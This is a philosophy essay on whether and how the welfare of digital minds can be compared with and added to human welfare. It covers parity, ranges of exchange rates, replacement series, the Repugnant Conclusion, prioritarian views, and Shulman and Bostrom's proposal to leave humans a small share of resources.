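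These forecasts also matter for the numbers claim, which depends on a similar condition. Suppose there are ten billion digital minds, towards the upper end of the estimates, and about eight billion humans with typical lives. If a typical digital life is worth between 0.1 and 10 typical human lives, the digital population is worth between one billion and 100 billion human lives. So even if we can add lives up, neither population outweighs the other.

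The median respondent to Caviola and Saad's survey expected digital minds to match the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one's creation. This does little to support the numbers claim, because respondents were told to consider only minds whose individual welfare capacity was at least roughly that of a typical human. The survey therefore assumed the comparison that a sceptic would question.

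### From greater gains to stronger claims

Even if a digital mind would definitely gain more than a human from some resource, it has the stronger claim only if resources should go wherever they produce the most welfare. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many moral theories reject this principle. Some hold that giving away your own possessions is admirable but not required, and that taking other people's possessions is wrong even if someone else would benefit more. Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise under which humans keep a small share of resources.

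They argue, though, that less demanding principles would also cause problems. If a government paid everyone a universal basic income, funded by taxes, and accepted rapidly multiplying digital minds as recipients, equal payments might have to fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead tried to give everyone equal benefits, it might pay for a year of digital life rather than a day of human life.

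The commentary replies that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits to people who need more support, and few of us think this is unfair to everyone else. Similarly, a government could pay humans more because they cost more to keep alive. This is a good answer to the argument about equal payments, and it also shows that need and efficiency can favour different recipients, since the digital mind is efficient partly because it needs so little. A government that distributed money according to need would have no reason to favour super-beneficiaries as such.

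Giving priority to the worst-off has a similar effect. Like the neighbour who loves opera, a thriving digital mind could gain more than a woman who can't heat her flat, even though she is worse off. But digital minds could also be among the worst-off. Shulman and Bostrom expect that companies might routinely delete minds once newer versions were available. If dying young is a great misfortune for someone who could have lived for centuries, such minds could have a strong claim to more time, whether or not they were efficient.

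A sceptic might want to block the argument earlier by showing that human and digital gains are incomparable, but this would remove one reason for giving resources to digital minds without providing any reason for humans to keep them. Suppose an unclaimed solar farm could power either a town of humans or a data centre full of digital minds. The utilitarian case for the data centre is that the digital minds would gain more. If the gains are incomparable, that claim is false, but so is the claim that the humans would gain at least as much, so there is no utilitarian case for the town either.

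There may be other reasons to favour the townspeople. Perhaps they built the solar farm or were promised its electricity, or communities may favour their own members. These reasons don't depend on the digital minds gaining less, and a defender of the town could give them without mentioning incomparability. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar appeals to group loyalty to justify oppression, and that digital minds who work alongside us may belong to our communities more than distant strangers do.

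A sceptic who denies that digital minds have any welfare is in a much stronger position. If they have none, only the humans can benefit from the solar farm, which is a reason to give it to them. But this sceptic needs evidence about digital minds, and doubts about comparing welfare are no substitute for it.

Complete incomparability also has implications that are hard to accept. Suppose someone could warm a swimming pool by one degree, but doing so would put a million digital minds in agony. If no human gain or loss is comparable with any digital one, we can't say that the digital minds' suffering outweighs the swimmers' comfort. The sceptic could still condemn the choice by adopting Korsgaard's rule that we may not make changes in the name of the good if they harm anyone. The same rule would protect humans from having to hand over what they own, but it favours whoever already has the resources.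 If digital minds owned a solar farm, people freezing next door could not demand a share on the ground that they would gain more.

A bounded range of exchange rates avoids this cost, because a million minds in agony outweigh a slightly warmer pool at any sensible rate. But it can't protect humans from every possible super-beneficiary. If the lowest rate is 0.001, a digital mind gains more than a human whenever m is above 1,000.

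Perhaps the sceptic could say that there is a lowest rate for digital pain but none for digital pleasure. Digital agony could then outweigh human comfort, but no amount of digital pleasure could outweigh a human loss. This view is consistent, but the sceptic would need to explain why pain is so much easier to compare than pleasure. There would also still be some super-beneficiaries, since a digital mind whose agony could be relieved with a little electricity would gain more from it than a comfortable human would.

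## Adding up lives that are only on a par

The simplest way to compare two possible futures, each with billions of human and digital lives, is to add up the welfare in each. This is easy if a single exchange rate converts digital welfare into human welfare. It is harder with a range of rates, because we can't treat lives that are on a par as if they were equally good.

Take again the human life at 80 and the digital life at 80, which is worth between 8 and 800 human units at rates from 0.1 to 10. Suppose that these incommensurable lives are also comparable, and therefore on a par. The arithmetic would be the same if they were incomparable.

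### Two acceptable replacements and a definite loss

Suppose the planners of a colony are deciding who will live there. None of the candidates exists yet, so replacing one with another doesn't kill anyone or take away anyone's home. The first plan includes a human whose life would score 80. Somebody proposes creating a digital mind instead, whose life would score 80 on its own scale. That life is not worse, so the planners agree. Then somebody proposes replacing the digital mind with a different human, whose life would score 79. That life isn't worse than the digital one either, since 79 lies between 8 and 800, so the planners agree again. But they have now exchanged a human life at 80 for one at 79, which is definitely worse.

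The colony could lose far more than one unit. A digital life that scores 9 is worth between 0.9 and 90 human units, so it is on a par with a human life at 80 and with a human life at 1. The colony could therefore move from the human life at 80 to the digital life, and then to the human life at 1, with each step acceptable. A round trip like this can divide the human score by almost the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, which is 100 here. It can also raise the score, if the second human's life is better than the first's.

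None of this could happen if the lives were equally good, because equality is transitive. Parity isn't transitive, and once parity is possible, "not worse than" isn't transitive either. So planners who check only that each change doesn't make things worse can't conclude that the whole series didn't make things worse. They have to compare the last plan with the first.

A related mistake affects the widely used Pareto principle, which says that one outcome is better than another if it is better for somebody and at least as good for everyone else. Many writers say "not worse" instead of "at least as good", which makes no difference if better, worse and equally good are the only possibilities. Hedden points out in *Parity and Pareto* that if things can be on a par, the reworded principle must be false, because it implies that there can be a series of outcomes in which each is better than the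 next and the last is better than the first.

The same thing happens if we apply a rule like this to places in the colony. Suppose the colony has two places to fill, and the planners think one plan is better than another if it puts a better life in one place and does not put a worse life in the other.

| Plan | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human life at 80 | Digital life at 79 |
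| 2 | Human life at 79 | Human life at 80 |
| 3 | Digital life at 80 | Human life at 79 |
| 4 | Digital life at 79 | Digital life at 80 |

By this rule, plan 1 is better than plan 2, because the life in its first place is better and the life in its second place is on a par. Similarly, plan 2 is better than plan 3, plan 3 is better than plan 4, and plan 4 is better than plan 1. Adding up the values of the lives avoids this circle. If r is the exchange rate, the totals are 80 + 79r, 159, 79 + 80r and 159r. All four totals equal 159 when r is 1, and every pair of plans changes order as r passes 1, so no plan is better than any other.

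### What two populations have in common

Parity between human and digital lives doesn't make every comparison of mixed populations rough. Suppose the colony will have the same thousand human residents under either of two plans, one with ten digital minds at 80 and the other with eleven digital minds of the same type at 75. The humans add the same amount to both totals, so they cancel out. The digital totals are 800 and 825, and the extra 25 digital units have positive value at every admissible rate, so the second plan is better. Working out a separate range for each plan would hide this, as it did for the lives with and without a hangnail.

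Let H be the change in total human welfare and D the change in total digital welfare, each on its own scale, so that the overall change is H + rD. Because this rises or falls steadily with r, we only have to check the two ends of the range. If the humans lose 50 and the digital minds gain 600, the change is +10 at the lowest rate and +5,950 at the highest, so the new population is better. If the digital minds gain only 400, the change is −10 at the lowest rate and +3,950 at the highest, so neither population is better.

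Digital welfare cancels in this way only between minds that share an exchange rate with human welfare. Suppose two very different designs of digital mind each have their own rate, anywhere from 0.1 to 10. If nothing connects the two rates, replacing a mind of one design at welfare 80 with a mind of the other at welfare 80 changes the total by anything from −792 to +792 human units. A developer who improves an existing design could therefore be sure of having made things better, while one who replaces it with a very different design might be unable to say, even if no humans were affected.

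### How replacements can hide a loss

Replacing a human life at 80 with a digital life at 80 changes the total by 80r − 80, which is between −72 and +720 human units. Ten such replacements change it by between −720 and +7,200. So the gap between the lowest and highest possible totals grows with the number of replacements.

Now suppose that the planners make ten replacements and also do something that lowers the welfare of the other human residents by 7,000 units. The second change alone would plainly make the colony worse. But at a rate of 10 the replacements add 7,200 units, for a net gain of 200, so the combined change isn't worse. Ten replacements can keep any loss to the other humans of less than 7,200 units, the welfare of 90 human lives at 80, from making the colony worse. They can also keep a gain from making it better. If the other humans gained 700 units, the new colony still wouldn't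 be better, because the replacements might be worth −720.

The errors in ten rough comparisons don't average out here, because the same exchange rate applies to all ten digital minds. If the rate is too high for one of them, it is too high for them all. By contrast, if we weighed ten parcels on a scale that was sometimes a little high and sometimes a little low, many of the errors would cancel. Narrowing the range of possible rates only slows the growth of the possible loss. If r runs from 0.9 to 1.1, each replacement is worth between −8 and +8, but a thousand replacements could still add up to a loss of almost 8,000.

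John Broome found a similar problem in the ethics of population. Many people think that we should make people happy but that creating extra happy people is neutral, neither good nor bad. Broome supposes that adding a person is neutral across a range of welfare levels. Adding someone at a neutral level can't leave the world exactly as good as before, because adding the same person at a slightly higher neutral level would be better, and the two results can't both be equal to the original. So neutrality has to be a form of incommensurability.

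In *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, Rabinowicz (2009) gives an example in which a bad change and a neutral change together don't make the world worse, though we would expect them to. In the first world, Adam's welfare is 3 and Eve's is 4. In the second, Eve's welfare is only 3, and a third person, Cain, exists with welfare of 3, which is a neutral level. In the third, Adam and Eve have the same welfare as in the first, and Cain exists with welfare of 1, also a neutral level. The first world isn't better than the third, because they differ only by a neutral addition. The second is better than the third, because it has more welfare, shared more equally. If the first world were better than the second, it would also be better than the third, which it isn't. So lowering Eve's welfare and adding Cain at 3 doesn't make the world worse. Broome calls this sort of neutrality "greedy", because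 a neutral addition can cancel out bad and good changes alike.

Replacing humans with digital minds is greedy even if the population stays the same size. Thornley discusses views on which a life contributes its welfare minus a critical level, with a range of admissible critical levels. If two populations are the same size, we subtract the same amount from both and it cancels, so on these views they are never incommensurable, provided that individual lives aren't. But the exchange rate multiplies only the digital lives, so it doesn't cancel when a digital mind takes a human's place. Somebody could reject Broome's neutral range altogether and still face the loss of 7,000 units.

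Rabinowicz replies to Broome that "neutral" is ambiguous. If a neutral change is one that leaves the value of the world exactly as it was, then combining it with a bad change should give a bad result. But if it is just one that makes the world neither better nor worse, we have no reason to expect the combined result to be bad. Adding Cain changes the world's value, though not for better or worse.

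The reply fits replacement well, because replacing a human life with a digital life on a par with it can change how much welfare there is. At the highest admissible rate, the digital life contains ten times as much welfare, and ten such lives could make up for a large loss to other people. Because the range of rates is bounded, each replacement can offset a loss of at most 720 units. If every positive rate were admissible, a single good digital life could offset any loss at some admissible rate. Still, explaining why the loss disappears doesn't make it easy to believe that the colony is no worse.

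Rabinowicz's other reply is that Broome's own theory is just as greedy. Broome thinks there is only one neutral level, but that it is vague which level that is. In a larger version of the example, Adam and Eve fall from 30 and 40 to 3, and a hundred extra people are added at 3. If the neutral level is 1, the new world scores 204 and the old one 68. If it is 3, the new world scores 0 and the old one 64. So on Broome's theory it is indeterminate whether this catastrophe for Adam and Eve has made the world worse. Broome finds it incredible that global warming, which harms many people but also changes who will exist, might not be bad overall. Rabinowicz answers that on Broome's theory, too, it might be indeterminate whether global warming is bad overall. Qizilbash had already argued in *The mere addition paradox, parity and vagueness* that greediness doesn't refute the parity view, because similar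 worries arise for vagueness.

Likewise, if the range of exchange rates reflects vagueness in "better", it is indeterminate whether the colony is worse. So greediness is no reason to prefer vagueness to parity, though it may be a reason to look harder for a narrower range.

Qizilbash, in *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, distinguishes two ways of using parity here. One is Rabinowicz's account in terms of permissible preferences. The other treats parity as rough equality, so that any significant improvement to one of two things on a par makes it better than the other. An excellent French meal and an excellent Italian meal may be on a par, but a much improved French meal would be better than the Italian one. Our digital life fails this test, since its score could rise from 10 to 790 and it would still be on a par with the human life. On the rough equality view, then, either the range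 of scores on a par with the human life is much narrower or the lives aren't on a par.

With a range from 0.9 to 1.1, the digital life at 80 is worth between 72 and 88, which is roughly equal to the human life in the ordinary sense. A thousand replacements could still hide a loss of almost 8,000 units, but that is less than a tenth of the 80,000 the thousand humans would have had. A loss of that size is much easier to accept, though it is less clear why anyone would expect such a narrow range for a mind very unlike ours.

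Broome also objects that treating neutrality as incommensurability looks like a "fudge". Incommensurability usually comes from a clash between different values, such as loyalty to one's country and love of one's family, and he thinks no such clash occurs when we merely add a person. Qizilbash answers that a single value can take different forms, as pleasure does in French and Italian food. Even if that answer fails, the objection has little force against parity between human and digital lives, because a schoolteacher's marriage and a digital mind's mathematical discoveries are different goods that seem to clash.

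### The series that leads to the Repugnant Conclusion

Adding up welfare can also favour enormous populations of people who have very little each. Ten billion human lives at 80 contain 800 billion units of welfare, while a trillion lives at 1, which are barely worth living, contain a trillion. Parfit used the name "Repugnant Conclusion" for the claim that, for any large population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better.

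Parfit showed that we can reach the same result without adding up totals. In world A, many people have excellent lives. World B has many more people, whose lives are very slightly less good, and it seems better than A. World C differs from B in the same way and seems better than B. The sequence continues to world Z, where a vast number of people have lives barely worth living. If each world is better than the one before it, and "better than" is transitive, then Z is better than A.

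A few philosophers avoid the conclusion by denying that "better than" is transitive. If we accept transitivity, we must instead find at least one world in the series that isn't better than the one before it. Chang's *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion* compares several ways of doing this, including Parfit's last proposal and her own.

Parfit thought that a world like A is better than any world like Z, however many people Z contains. It is hard to say where in the series this superiority begins. If it began between two neighbouring worlds, a tiny fall in the quality of life would be so bad that no number of extra people could make up for it, which is hard to believe. Parfit therefore proposed a zone in the middle of the series where each world is only imprecisely equal to the one before. The last world before the zone is better than every world after the zone, whatever their size, but no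 world is better than its neighbour in this way.

Chang has two objections to Parfit's solution. First, if imprecise equality is a kind of equality, a large enough improvement should turn it into betterness. We could then add enough people to each world in the zone to make it better than the one before, and the series would continue past the zone, where the abrupt jump would reappear. Second, she doubts that the solution is general enough. Suppose a world of 1,000 people with upper-class lives changes in fifty steps, each adding one person and slightly lowering everyone's quality of life, until it has 1,050 people with lower-class lives. Each step may look like an improvement, but the last world doesn't seem better than the first. Yet a large enough number of lower-class lives might well be better than 1,000 upper-class ones, so the first world doesn't have the unlimited superiority that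 Parfit's solution needs.

She proposes that somewhere in the series neighbouring worlds are on a par. She thinks that a large gain in numbers can always compensate for a small loss of quality, but that compensating for a loss doesn't have to make things better. If you have no vanilla for a chocolate cake, you might add orange essence, and the cake could be on a par with the usual one. Similarly, a world with slightly worse lives and many more people might be on a par with its predecessor. Not every step in the series is then an improvement, so we can't infer that Z is better than A.

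If A is better than Z, more than one pair of neighbours must be on a par, as Toby Handfield has shown. Suppose that P and Q were the only such pair, and that every other step from A to Z were an improvement. Then P would be at least as good as A, and Z at least as good as Q. Since A is better than Z, P would be better than Q, so they would not be on a par.

Handfield and Rabinowicz's more serious objection is that the parity must persist however many people we add to Q. If a billion extra people would make Q better than P, we could put the larger Q into the series and continue. But Q's people are only slightly worse off than P's, and it is hard to believe that no number of them would make Q better.

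Chang accepts that parity must persist and argues that in some worlds numbers stop making a difference. She suggests that a billion people living at subsistence level is on a par with any larger number at the same level. Extra lives add some value, but the fact that the world has vast numbers of people at subsistence level swamps it. She gives a similar example about pain. Sixty-five years of excruciating torture and seventy years of slightly milder torture would each ruin a person's prospects of a normal life. Chang holds that the two are on a par and would remain so however many years we added.

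This seems hard to accept. A victim who has already had sixty-five years of torture has an excellent reason to want it to stop, and the next five years still harm them even though a normal life is already out of reach. It also fits poorly with the start of the series, where extra people are supposed to make the world better. According to Chang, Rabinowicz instead explains persistence by holding that several views about value are acceptable, and that some of them will favour P however large Q becomes. This doesn't require numbers to stop mattering, though someone convinced that a large enough Q must be better will reject the views that favour P.

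### From human lives to slight digital ones

Digital minds make the series less hypothetical, since people can copy software in huge numbers. Suppose that world A contains ten billion humans at 80, for a total of 800 billion human units. World Z contains digital minds that each score 0.01 on their own scale, perhaps because each runs for a few mildly pleasant seconds and then stops. Each of these lives is worth between 0.001 and 0.1 human units. So Z is worse than A at every rate if it has fewer than 8 trillion minds, and better at every rate if it has more than 800 trillion. In between, the two worlds are on a par.

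Rough exchange rates therefore delay the digital version of the Repugnant Conclusion but don't prevent it. They make Z and A incommensurable over a wide range of numbers, but the parity eventually ends, and Handfield and Rabinowicz showed that a solution needs parity that persists.

Taking the series in small steps makes no difference. The first step might replace the ten billion humans at 80 with 102 billion digital minds at 79. The digital minds are worth at least 805.8 billion human units, compared with 800 billion for the humans, so they are better at every exchange rate. After that, every world contains digital minds of a single kind, so the exchange rate cancels. The imprecision between kinds therefore affects only the first step, where it raises the number of minds needed by a factor of about ten.

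A sceptic could avoid the conclusion by denying that there is a lowest rate, but this also implies that a trillion superb digital lives wouldn't be better than one human life that is barely worth living.

Chang's solution doesn't rely on exchange rates, so it might apply within the digital part of the series. As the lives get slighter, they eventually become too short for friendship, memory or any project. Many people would find it plausible that something important changes at that point, and that ten billion full digital lives are not worse than any number of pleasant seconds spread over separate minds. The change seems at least as noticeable as the one from lower-class human lives to lives at subsistence.

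But the view that numbers can stop mattering also has more troubling implications for minds that people can copy. Suppose additional lives that are barely good add no value once there are a billion of them. Then a company already running a billion such minds wouldn't make the world better by creating a billion more. If the same were true of bad lives, a company running a billion minds in agony wouldn't make things worse by copying them all. Chang doesn't claim this, since her example about torture concerns years within one life. But she would need to explain why additional lives can stop mattering when they are barely good but not when they are terrible.

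Critical levels offer another way to block the conclusion that enough slight digital lives would make world Z better than world A. Suppose that a life contributes its welfare minus a critical level, which could be anything from 0 to 4 human units. A slight digital life is worth at most 0.1, so it contributes a little if the critical level is 0 and subtracts almost 4 if the critical level is 4. World Z is therefore never better than world A, however many of these lives it contains, and this view doesn't require the claim that numbers stop mattering.

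Unfortunately, it makes neutrality extremely greedy. Thornley considers blank lives, which contain nothing good or bad for those who live them, and shows that adding enough of them to the better of two populations can stop it from being better, however large the difference. Suppose one population has ten billion humans at 80, plus some digital minds that were started and left idle, feeling nothing good or bad, and the other has ten billion humans at −80. Without the idle minds, the happy population is ahead by 1,600 billion units. But at a critical level of 4, each idle mind subtracts 4, so with more than 400 billion of them the happy population is no longer better than the miserable one. That is very hard to accept, and if idle minds count as lives at all, 400 billion of them might not cost much to make.

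### Priority for the worse off

Someone who dislikes these results may object to the way welfare is added up. Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A simple version adds up the square roots of people's welfare, so that raising someone from 0 to 1 counts for more than raising someone from 80 to 81.

Nobody can say whether the human at 80 or the digital mind at 80 is worse off, because the digital mind is worse off at the lowest rate and the human is worse off at the highest. If the human's welfare falls to 5, the human is worse off at every rate, because the digital life is worth at least 8. So this sort of priority for the worse off has a clear target only in some cases, just as totals can be ranked only in some cases.

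Priority can make the exchange rate matter less, though. Suppose the human and the digital mind could each go from 80 to 81 on their own scales. If we add up welfare, the digital gain counts for between 0.1 and 10 times as much as the human one. If we add up square roots, it counts for between about 0.32 and 3.2 times as much. If we add up logarithms, which favour the worse off more strongly, the two gains count the same at every rate. A higher rate makes the digital gain larger, but it also makes the digital mind better off, so its gain gets less priority. With logarithms, these two effects cancel. Logarithms work only for lives above zero, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm.

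Prioritarianism gives humans little protection from replacement. Suppose we can replace a happy human with ten digital minds that are each far better off at every admissible rate. Even with a strong priority for the worse off, the ten minds add more value than the human did, so the replacement makes the world better. We can repeat this until no humans are left. Views that maximise total or average welfare have the same implication.

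Group prioritarianism is an attempt to avoid this while counting only welfare. It gives priority to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. We add up the welfare within each group, apply a function such as the square root to each total, and add the results. The more welfare the digital minds already have, the less an extra unit for them counts, so at some point keeping another human does more good than adding ten more digital minds.

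How much this protects humans depends heavily on the function. If digital minds get 1,000 times as much welfare as humans from the same resources, the square root version gives humans a share of 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent, while the logarithmic version gives them half. These figures assume that we know the exchange rate between digital and human welfare. Suppose instead that digital minds get 1,000 points on their own scale for each point a human would get, and that a digital point is worth between 0.1 and 10 human points. Digital minds are then between 100 and 10,000 times as efficient, and the best share for humans on the square root version is between 0.01 per cent and about 1 per cent. Any two shares within that range are incommensurable. But giving humans nothing is worse at every rate than giving them 0.01 per cent, so the main conclusion still holds.

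The view gives much less guidance when the two groups are on a par. Suppose that a unit of resources produces one point on either scale and that each group has half the resources. If the rate is 0.1, the digital group is worse off, and if it is 10, the human group is. On the square root version, the best share for humans could then be anywhere from 9 to 91 per cent, depending on the rate. On the logarithmic version, it is still half, whichever group is worse off. But it is also half when digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient and end up with 1,000 times as much welfare. That looks more like equal shares of resources than priority for the worse off.

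Because each group gets an equal share, it also matters how groups are counted. If there were ninety-nine kinds of digital mind, and each were a group, the logarithmic version would give humans a one per cent share. To prevent people from improving the world by inventing groups, the view's defender holds that populations containing different groups are incomparable, so creating a new group of digital minds is never an improvement. But replacing all humans with digital minds that each belong to a new group wouldn't make the world worse either. The defender answers that we can't put every new mind in its own group, since we would have to treat each one differently in society. If groups correspond to kinds of mind, however, designers could do it by making each mind sufficiently different.

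Comparing groups by their totals also has an odd result when one group has very many members with low welfare. Suppose there are 8 billion humans at 80 and 100 trillion digital minds at 1 on their own scale. Each digital mind's welfare is worth between 0.1 and 10 human units, depending on the rate, so every digital mind is worse off than every human. But the digital total is worth at least 10 trillion human units and the human total is only 640 billion, so humans are the worse-off group at every rate, and group prioritarianism would favour them. Its defender suggests measuring a group's welfare so that extra members count for less as the group grows and the average matters more. On that measure, the digital minds would probably be the worse-off group at every rate, and they would get the priority that was supposed to protect humans.

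## Choosing between lives on a par, with and without risk

Planners who learn that two lives are on a par still have to choose between them. Philosophers disagree about which rule planners should follow even when the outcome of each choice is certain, and risk makes the question harder.

### When no plan is best

Suppose the planners use a range of exchange rates. A permissive rule would let them choose any plan that isn't worse than another available plan. A strict rule would let them choose a plan only if, at some rate in the range, it is at least as good as all the others. The rules agree when there are only two plans, because if neither is worse, each is at least as good as the other at some rate, and both rules allow either choice.

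With three plans, the rules can disagree. Suppose the colony has two places to fill, and the planners can create two humans at 80, two digital minds at 80 on their own scale, or one of each. If welfare adds up and the exchange rate r can be anywhere from 0.1 to 10, the totals are 160, 160r and 80 + 80r. The mixed plan has a higher total than two humans when r is above 1, and a higher total than two digital minds when r is below 1. It is not worse than either, so the permissive rule allows it. But two digital minds have the highest total when r is above 1, and two humans do when r is below 1. The mixed plan is best only when r is 1 and all three plans tie at 160, so the strict rule allows it only because of the tie.

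If the human in the mixed plan would score 79 instead of 80, the tie disappears and the strict rule forbids the plan. The permissive rule still allows it, because the plan beats two humans when r is above 1.0125 and two digital minds when r is below 0.9875. The permissive rule would allow the plan even if the human scored only 9. The mixed total would then be 9 + 80r, which is 809 at the highest rate, compared with 160 for two humans, and 17 at the lowest rate, compared with 16 for two digital minds. But at every rate one of the other plans is better by at least 71 units, so anyone with a definite opinion about the rate would reject the mixed plan, which is a strong reason to prefer the strict rule.

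The planners could reply that the strict rule forbids the mixed plan without telling them what they should have chosen instead, since neither two humans nor two digital minds would have been better. This reply is reasonable if the lives are on a par, because then there is no true rate. It is much weaker if the range represents ignorance, because then the planners know that one of the other plans is better, but not which one.

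The mixed plan does better if welfare doesn't simply add up. Some people would think a colony with both kinds of mind is better for its variety. The square root version of group prioritarianism also favours the mixed plan. With every life at 80, the plan is best at all rates between about 0.17 and 5.8, so the strict rule allows it without a tie.

Neither rule prevents the series of replacements that took the colony from a human at 80 to a human at 1, because each replacement is a choice between only two options, and the rules agree in such choices. Planners who don't want to keep track of earlier replacements can avoid such losses by picking one admissible rate and using it every time.

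### What parity allows, according to Chang

Chang holds that choosing between two things on a par is different from choosing between two incomparable things. If a human life and a digital life are incomparable, creating either one is not a mistake, but only because the question of which to create has no rational answer. If they are on a par, the question has an answer, roughly that creating either is permissible. On this view, parity extends the range of choices that people can justify.

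Joshua Gert proposed defining value relations by mistakes in choice, so that one thing is better than another if it would be a mistake not to choose it. Chang objects that Gert's definitions of parity also fit incomparable things, since it is no mistake to choose either of them, even after a small improvement to one. She also objects that his definition of "better" rules out satisficing, the view that we may sometimes settle for less than the best. It may or may not be wrong to create a good digital life when a better one was possible, and it does seem odd for the meaning of "better" to decide this.

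In practice, parity and incomparability often leave planners in the same position. Whether the solar farm's benefits to the town and to the data centre are on a par or incomparable, welfare doesn't decide between them. The difference matters more when the benefits change. If the gains are on a par because the range of exchange rates is bounded, a large enough gain for the digital minds would make the data centre the better choice, but no gain would be large enough if human and digital gains can't be compared at all.

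### Giving each agent equal say

Planners could give every agent's preferences the same influence instead of asking who gains more. The simplest method is to rescale each agent's utilities so that their worst option counts as 0 and their best as 1, and then add the results. Suppose the planners can give the solar farm's power to one human, give it to one digital mind, or split it.

| Option | Human's utility | Digital mind's utility | Human, rescaled | Digital mind, rescaled | Sum |
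|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the human | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Split | 8 | 500 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| All to the digital mind | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The split wins, and multiplying the digital mind's utilities by a million would change nothing.

Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that parties who don't care about one another would accept equal say as a basis for cooperation. If the digital mind could easily build its own power station and the human could not, the digital mind might have no reason to accept the split. Weighting agents by their bargaining power would fix this, but it would not guide people who want to help the vulnerable even when the vulnerable have little bargaining power.

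The result can also depend on options that nobody chooses. Suppose the planners could also build a much larger data centre, worth 10,000 to the digital mind and nothing to the human. The digital mind's rescaled utility for the split falls from 0.5 to 0.05, which lowers the split's sum to 0.85. Giving everything to the human, which still has a sum of 1, now ranks above the split, although neither agent values either option differently than before.

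Equal say would also give a thousand copies of the digital mind a thousand times its influence. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a similar problem with voting, and suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. The copies of a digital mind could likewise share one say, but this would seem less fair after they had spent years apart and come to want different things.

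### Leaving humans a ten-thousandth

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that seems to make comparisons between humans and digital minds unnecessary. They consider three ways of dividing the world's future resources:

- Policy A gives everything to humans.
- Policy B gives everything to super-beneficiaries.
- Policy C gives 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans.

They estimate that a total utilitarian would like B most and consider C about 99.99 per cent as good. They think C may be over 90 per cent as desirable as A from an ordinary human perspective. Each percentage compares two policies from a single standpoint, so we can make both comparisons without saying how much a human gain is worth in digital gains.

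If both estimates are right, C also does well at every exchange rate r. Let H be humans' welfare if they had all the resources, and let D be the digital minds' welfare, on their own scale, if they had them all. Assume that each group would have zero welfare if it had nothing. No policy can produce more than H + rD. If humans keep 90 per cent of the benefit and digital welfare is proportional to resources, C produces 0.9H + 0.9999rD, which is at least 90 per cent of H + rD whatever r is. So even someone who thinks every positive rate is admissible could accept C as close to the best.

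This result depends on the claim about humans. If human welfare were also proportional to resources, C would give humans 0.01 per cent of what they could have had, and C might be far from best at low exchange rates. If rD were 0.12H, for example, C would produce about 12 per cent as much welfare as A.

Shulman and Bostrom support the figure of over 90 per cent only by saying that digital minds would make possible wealth many orders of magnitude greater than today's. Whether that is enough to justify the figure depends on how quickly extra wealth stops benefiting people. If nobody benefits from having more than a thousand times today's wealth, and humans' 0.01 per cent is worth more than that, humans lose nothing.

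But suppose that each tenfold increase in wealth, starting from today's level, benefits humans by the same amount. If the total were ten billion times today's human wealth, A would give humans ten of these increases. C would leave them with a million times today's wealth, which is six increases, or 60 per cent of the benefit. They would get 90 per cent only if the total were 10⁴⁰ times today's human wealth. People who want as many human descendants as possible, all living well, would lose even more under C, since a ten-thousandth of the resources might support only a ten-thousandth of the descendants.

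The figure is therefore plausible for people who mainly want secure and comfortable lives for a population of about the present size, but much less plausible for people with larger ambitions. Some people might also object to living as a tiny, dependent minority, however rich they were. Shulman and Bostrom say the harder problem is keeping either side from trampling the other later. They mention one approach, creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement, but recognise that designing minds to consent to it may be objectionable.

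They recommend C partly as a hedge against moral error. If A and B are both real possibilities, they think it is attractive to reduce the chance of each in exchange for a greater chance of C. This is advice about risk, and the principles for risky choices between incommensurable outcomes are disputed.

### Opaque sweetening

Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010) raised a puzzle about such choices that philosophers now call opaque sweetening. In a version for the colony, two sealed files each contain the plan for one life, and the planners will carry out one of them. A fair coin toss decided which file contains the human life at 80 and which contains the digital life at 80. The life in the left file then gets one more pleasant afternoon.

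| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left file | Improved human life | Improved digital life |
| Right file | Digital life | Human life |

It seems obvious that the planners should take the left file. It offers a half chance of the improved human life and a half chance of the improved digital life, while the right file offers the same chances of the unimproved lives. This reasoning relies on Stochastic Dominance. Under the basic form of this principle, one gamble is better than another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as great a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome a greater chance.

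But if the coin landed heads, the left file contains an improved human life and the right file a digital life, and the small improvement doesn't make the human life better than the digital one. If it landed tails, the left file contains an improved digital life, which isn't better than the human life in the right file either. Planners who take the right file can therefore be certain they aren't passing up a better life. Some philosophers conclude that the planners may take either file.

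In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson defend Stochastic Dominance against the principle behind this second line of reasoning, which they call Statewise Maximality. Under this principle, you need not disprefer a gamble that is guaranteed not to lead to an outcome you disprefer. They reject two standard arguments for Statewise Maximality, one from full information and one from the primacy of final outcomes.

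Their conclusion seems right. Before anyone added the pleasant afternoon, the two files offered the same chances of the same lives, so there was no reason to prefer either. Adding something good to one file should be a reason to choose that file. The range of exchange rates supports the same answer. If the afternoon adds 1 point on either scale, the left file is worth 40.5 + 40.5r on average and the right file 40 + 40r, so the left file is worth more at every rate.

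### A dominance argument against incommensurability

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears's *Share the Sugar* (2024), retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* in 2025, presents a new puzzle that arises even if we reject comparisons made one state at a time, as in opaque sweetening. They call two lives "incomparable" whenever neither is better and they are not equally good, so their argument also challenges parity.

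In their example, Patricia could become an artist or a banker. Suppose that neither life would be better for her and that a slight improvement to the artist's life wouldn't change this. Imagine two lotteries that are settled by the same toss of a fair coin and affect only two people.

| | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Artist | Banker | Improved artist | Banker |
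| Second person | Banker | Artist | Improved artist | Banker |

Tarsney and colleagues rely mainly on two principles:

- Negative Dominance: if no possible outcome of lottery X is at least as good as any possible outcome of lottery Y, then X isn't better than Y.
- Personal Good: suppose everybody has the same chance of existing in X as in Y. If, for every individual and every life, X gives that individual at least as great a chance as Y does of a life at least as good as that one, then X is at least as good as Y. If X also gives somebody a greater chance of this for some life, then X is better.

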